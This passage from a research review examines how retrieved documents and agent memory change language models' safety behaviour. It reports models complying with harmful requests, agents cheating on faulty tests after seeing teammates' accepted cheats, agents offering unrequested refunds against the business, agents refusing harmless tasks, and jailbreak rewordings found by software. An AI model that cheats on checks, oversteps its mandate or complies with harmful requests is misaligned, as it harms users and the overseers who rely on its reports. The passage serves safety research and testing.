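Every model complied with harmful requests far more often when the answer was in its context. Documents that were related but didn't contain the answer had mixed effects. According to a majority vote of three safety classifiers, responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful with related documents as with none, or less harmful. Phi's responses were slightly more harmful, and Qwen's were clearly more harmful. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain the requested information and then supplied it from its own knowledge.

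Adding random documents to the prompt made all five models safer, so a longer prompt alone doesn't weaken refusals. But the reason given in many of these refusals was that the documents lacked the information, not that the request was harmful, so a model may comply when retrieval finds a better match.

The two studies therefore differ on how much harm safe documents do. Their questions may explain some of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built theirs around facts from particular Wikipedia articles, and a small model may not know those facts. An and colleagues included open-ended requests, such as writing a misleading speech, that a model can fulfil without knowing any particular fact.

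Both studies retrieved encyclopaedia text for its facts, not as examples of how to respond. They show that refusal can depend on the retrieved documents, which is how retrieval could make a model's dispositions less consistent. Neither study compared rewordings of the same question, so they don't show how much refusal would vary with the wording.

### Past tasks as examples

Agents with a memory do something closer to retrieving demonstrations. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store short lessons from the tasks they complete and retrieve the three most relevant at each step. The models' weights never change. The agents first built up a memory from harmless tasks only, then received harmful tasks.

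The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks that the agents carried out. For the last column, the researchers replaced the retrieved lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

| Model | No memory | Retrieved lessons | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

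The content of the lessons caused nearly all of the increase. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that the lessons mostly showed how to get a task done and that none showed when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

Retrieval can make an agent's dispositions inconsistent over time. In simulated household tasks, the rate of harmful actions rose soon after the agents started storing lessons and never returned to its original level. An agent could refuse a request one week and carry it out the next, even though nobody had changed its weights or stored anything harmful.

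*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger change in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, with the strategies it had learned added to its prompt, it refused 54.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The remaining responses, about a quarter, were neither refusals nor working harmful code.

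They also gave leading models invented records of past cases and the feedback each had received. In one scenario, customers had praised a service agent for giving refunds, and the agent began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of 40 such cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. A datastore that keeps popular answers could have the same effect.

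In most of these experiments the agent wrote its own records, whereas a developer can choose what goes into a datastore of training documents. Shao and colleagues also seem to have included the strategies in every prompt, without searching for the closest match. Their first result is about what accumulates in memory and gives little evidence about which records a particular request would retrieve.

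### Reading, debating and copying

Text that contains no examples of behavior can also shift a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after the models debated or read texts. They also gave them tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, to see whether the models' actions changed too.

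After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. Reading had smaller effects. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions on topics such as gun control, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The answers tended to move towards the politics of the text. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question even without any debate or reading in between.

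Retrieval usually adds a few short passages, so it more closely resembles the condition in which the models did their own web research, which left mostly excerpts and summaries in the prompt. In that condition, Grok 4 changed only 10.8% of its stated positions and GPT-5 only 1.7%. But Grok 4's actions changed about as often after research (24.7%) as after reading (23.3%). Asking a model for its opinions could therefore miss changes in how it acts.

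It is hard to tell which sentences changed the models' answers. In a selection of conservative texts, Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question. The share of answers that changed stayed at 90% for Grok 4 and fell from 16.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. An operator therefore could not rely on deleting the passages about a topic to keep a datastore from influencing a model's view of it.

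These experiments differ from retrieval in two ways. The researchers chose the debates and books, whereas a retriever chooses documents to match each request. The text also built up over a long session, while a retrieval system typically starts each request with a fresh set of documents.

The most recent evidence concerns agents that see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The behaviour depended strongly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

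Labelling bad examples as bad gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer labelled the cheats and rejected nearly all of them, 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one. A developer who stores bad answers as warnings, with a "rejected" label, might therefore be giving the model a method to copy. But Vaid's agents saw solutions to the same problem they were working on, in a file shared by the team. A similarity search would often return less exact matches, which may be harder to copy.

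### How a datastore could make conduct more uniform

Retrieval could also make a model's dispositions more consistent. A model's reaction to an unusual request depends on how its training generalised, and may vary with the wording. If every rewording retrieved the same approved precedents, the model would have the same guidance each time.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, provide some support for this. They found that the more closely a stored task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this "experience-following". Whether it helps depends on what is in the store. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents based on GPT-4o-mini completed correctly.

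| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Only correct attempts | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues found that agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that stored nothing new, because they copied their own mistakes. Storing only correct attempts worked best, but selecting them required knowing the right answers. To do the same for conduct, reviewers would have to decide which responses were good. The study measured task success, so it supports claims about consistent conduct only by analogy.

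Suppose the operator in the invented example improves the search so that all five rewordings fetch the stored refusal, and the model then refuses each one 90% of the time. The spread would fall from 29 points to 0, and the average refusal rate would rise from 66% to 90%. To improve the search, the operator could try storing each precedent in several wordings, or having a model restate every request in a standard form before searching. Both would need testing. A restatement, for example, could drop the detail that made a request harmful.

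The precedents also have to be correct and agree with one another. A system that complies with every harmful request also has a spread of 0, so the spread has to be read alongside the average. Under posterior drift, a datastore could lead a model to give everyone the same outdated answer. When Zhao and colleagues added refusals of harmful tasks to an agent's memory, it carried out fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones, so it became more uniform partly by refusing tasks it should have done.

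### What this means for testing before release

Developers often test a model's safety without retrieval, and the result may not hold once someone connects a datastore. Of the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Qwen-2.5 was the third safest without documents, but the least safe with documents related to the question or containing the answer. Safety testing therefore has to cover the whole deployed system, including the retriever, the datastore and the instructions that accompany the documents. A company that releases only the weights can't test every datastore its customers might connect, so whoever builds the final system is partly responsible for testing it.

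Testers would also need several rewordings of each request, and should report the spread and the lowest refusal rate alongside the average. A short list of requests leaves most of a large datastore untested. Han's 300 test requests, which retrieved about nine examples each, could have covered at most 29% of the datastore. One remedy is to take each stored document and write a request that would retrieve it.

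An and colleagues used software to find wordings that made Llama-3 8B answer harmful questions it had refused. Most of the wordings that worked without retrieval failed when retrieval was added. When they searched for wordings with a particular set of documents in the prompt, those wordings worked well with that set but less well in the full system, because the reworded requests retrieved different documents. An attack that fails in testing may therefore succeed after an update to the datastore.

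Updating the document collection doesn't require repeating every test, however. If the weights and instructions stay the same, an update can only affect requests for which the search now returns different documents or the same ones in a different order. The operator can rerun the search for all the test requests, which takes far less computation than generating answers, and repeat the full test only where the results have changed. This requires a record of the original search results. The comparison doesn't cover requests outside the test set, so an update that adds a new kind of document also calls for new test requests.
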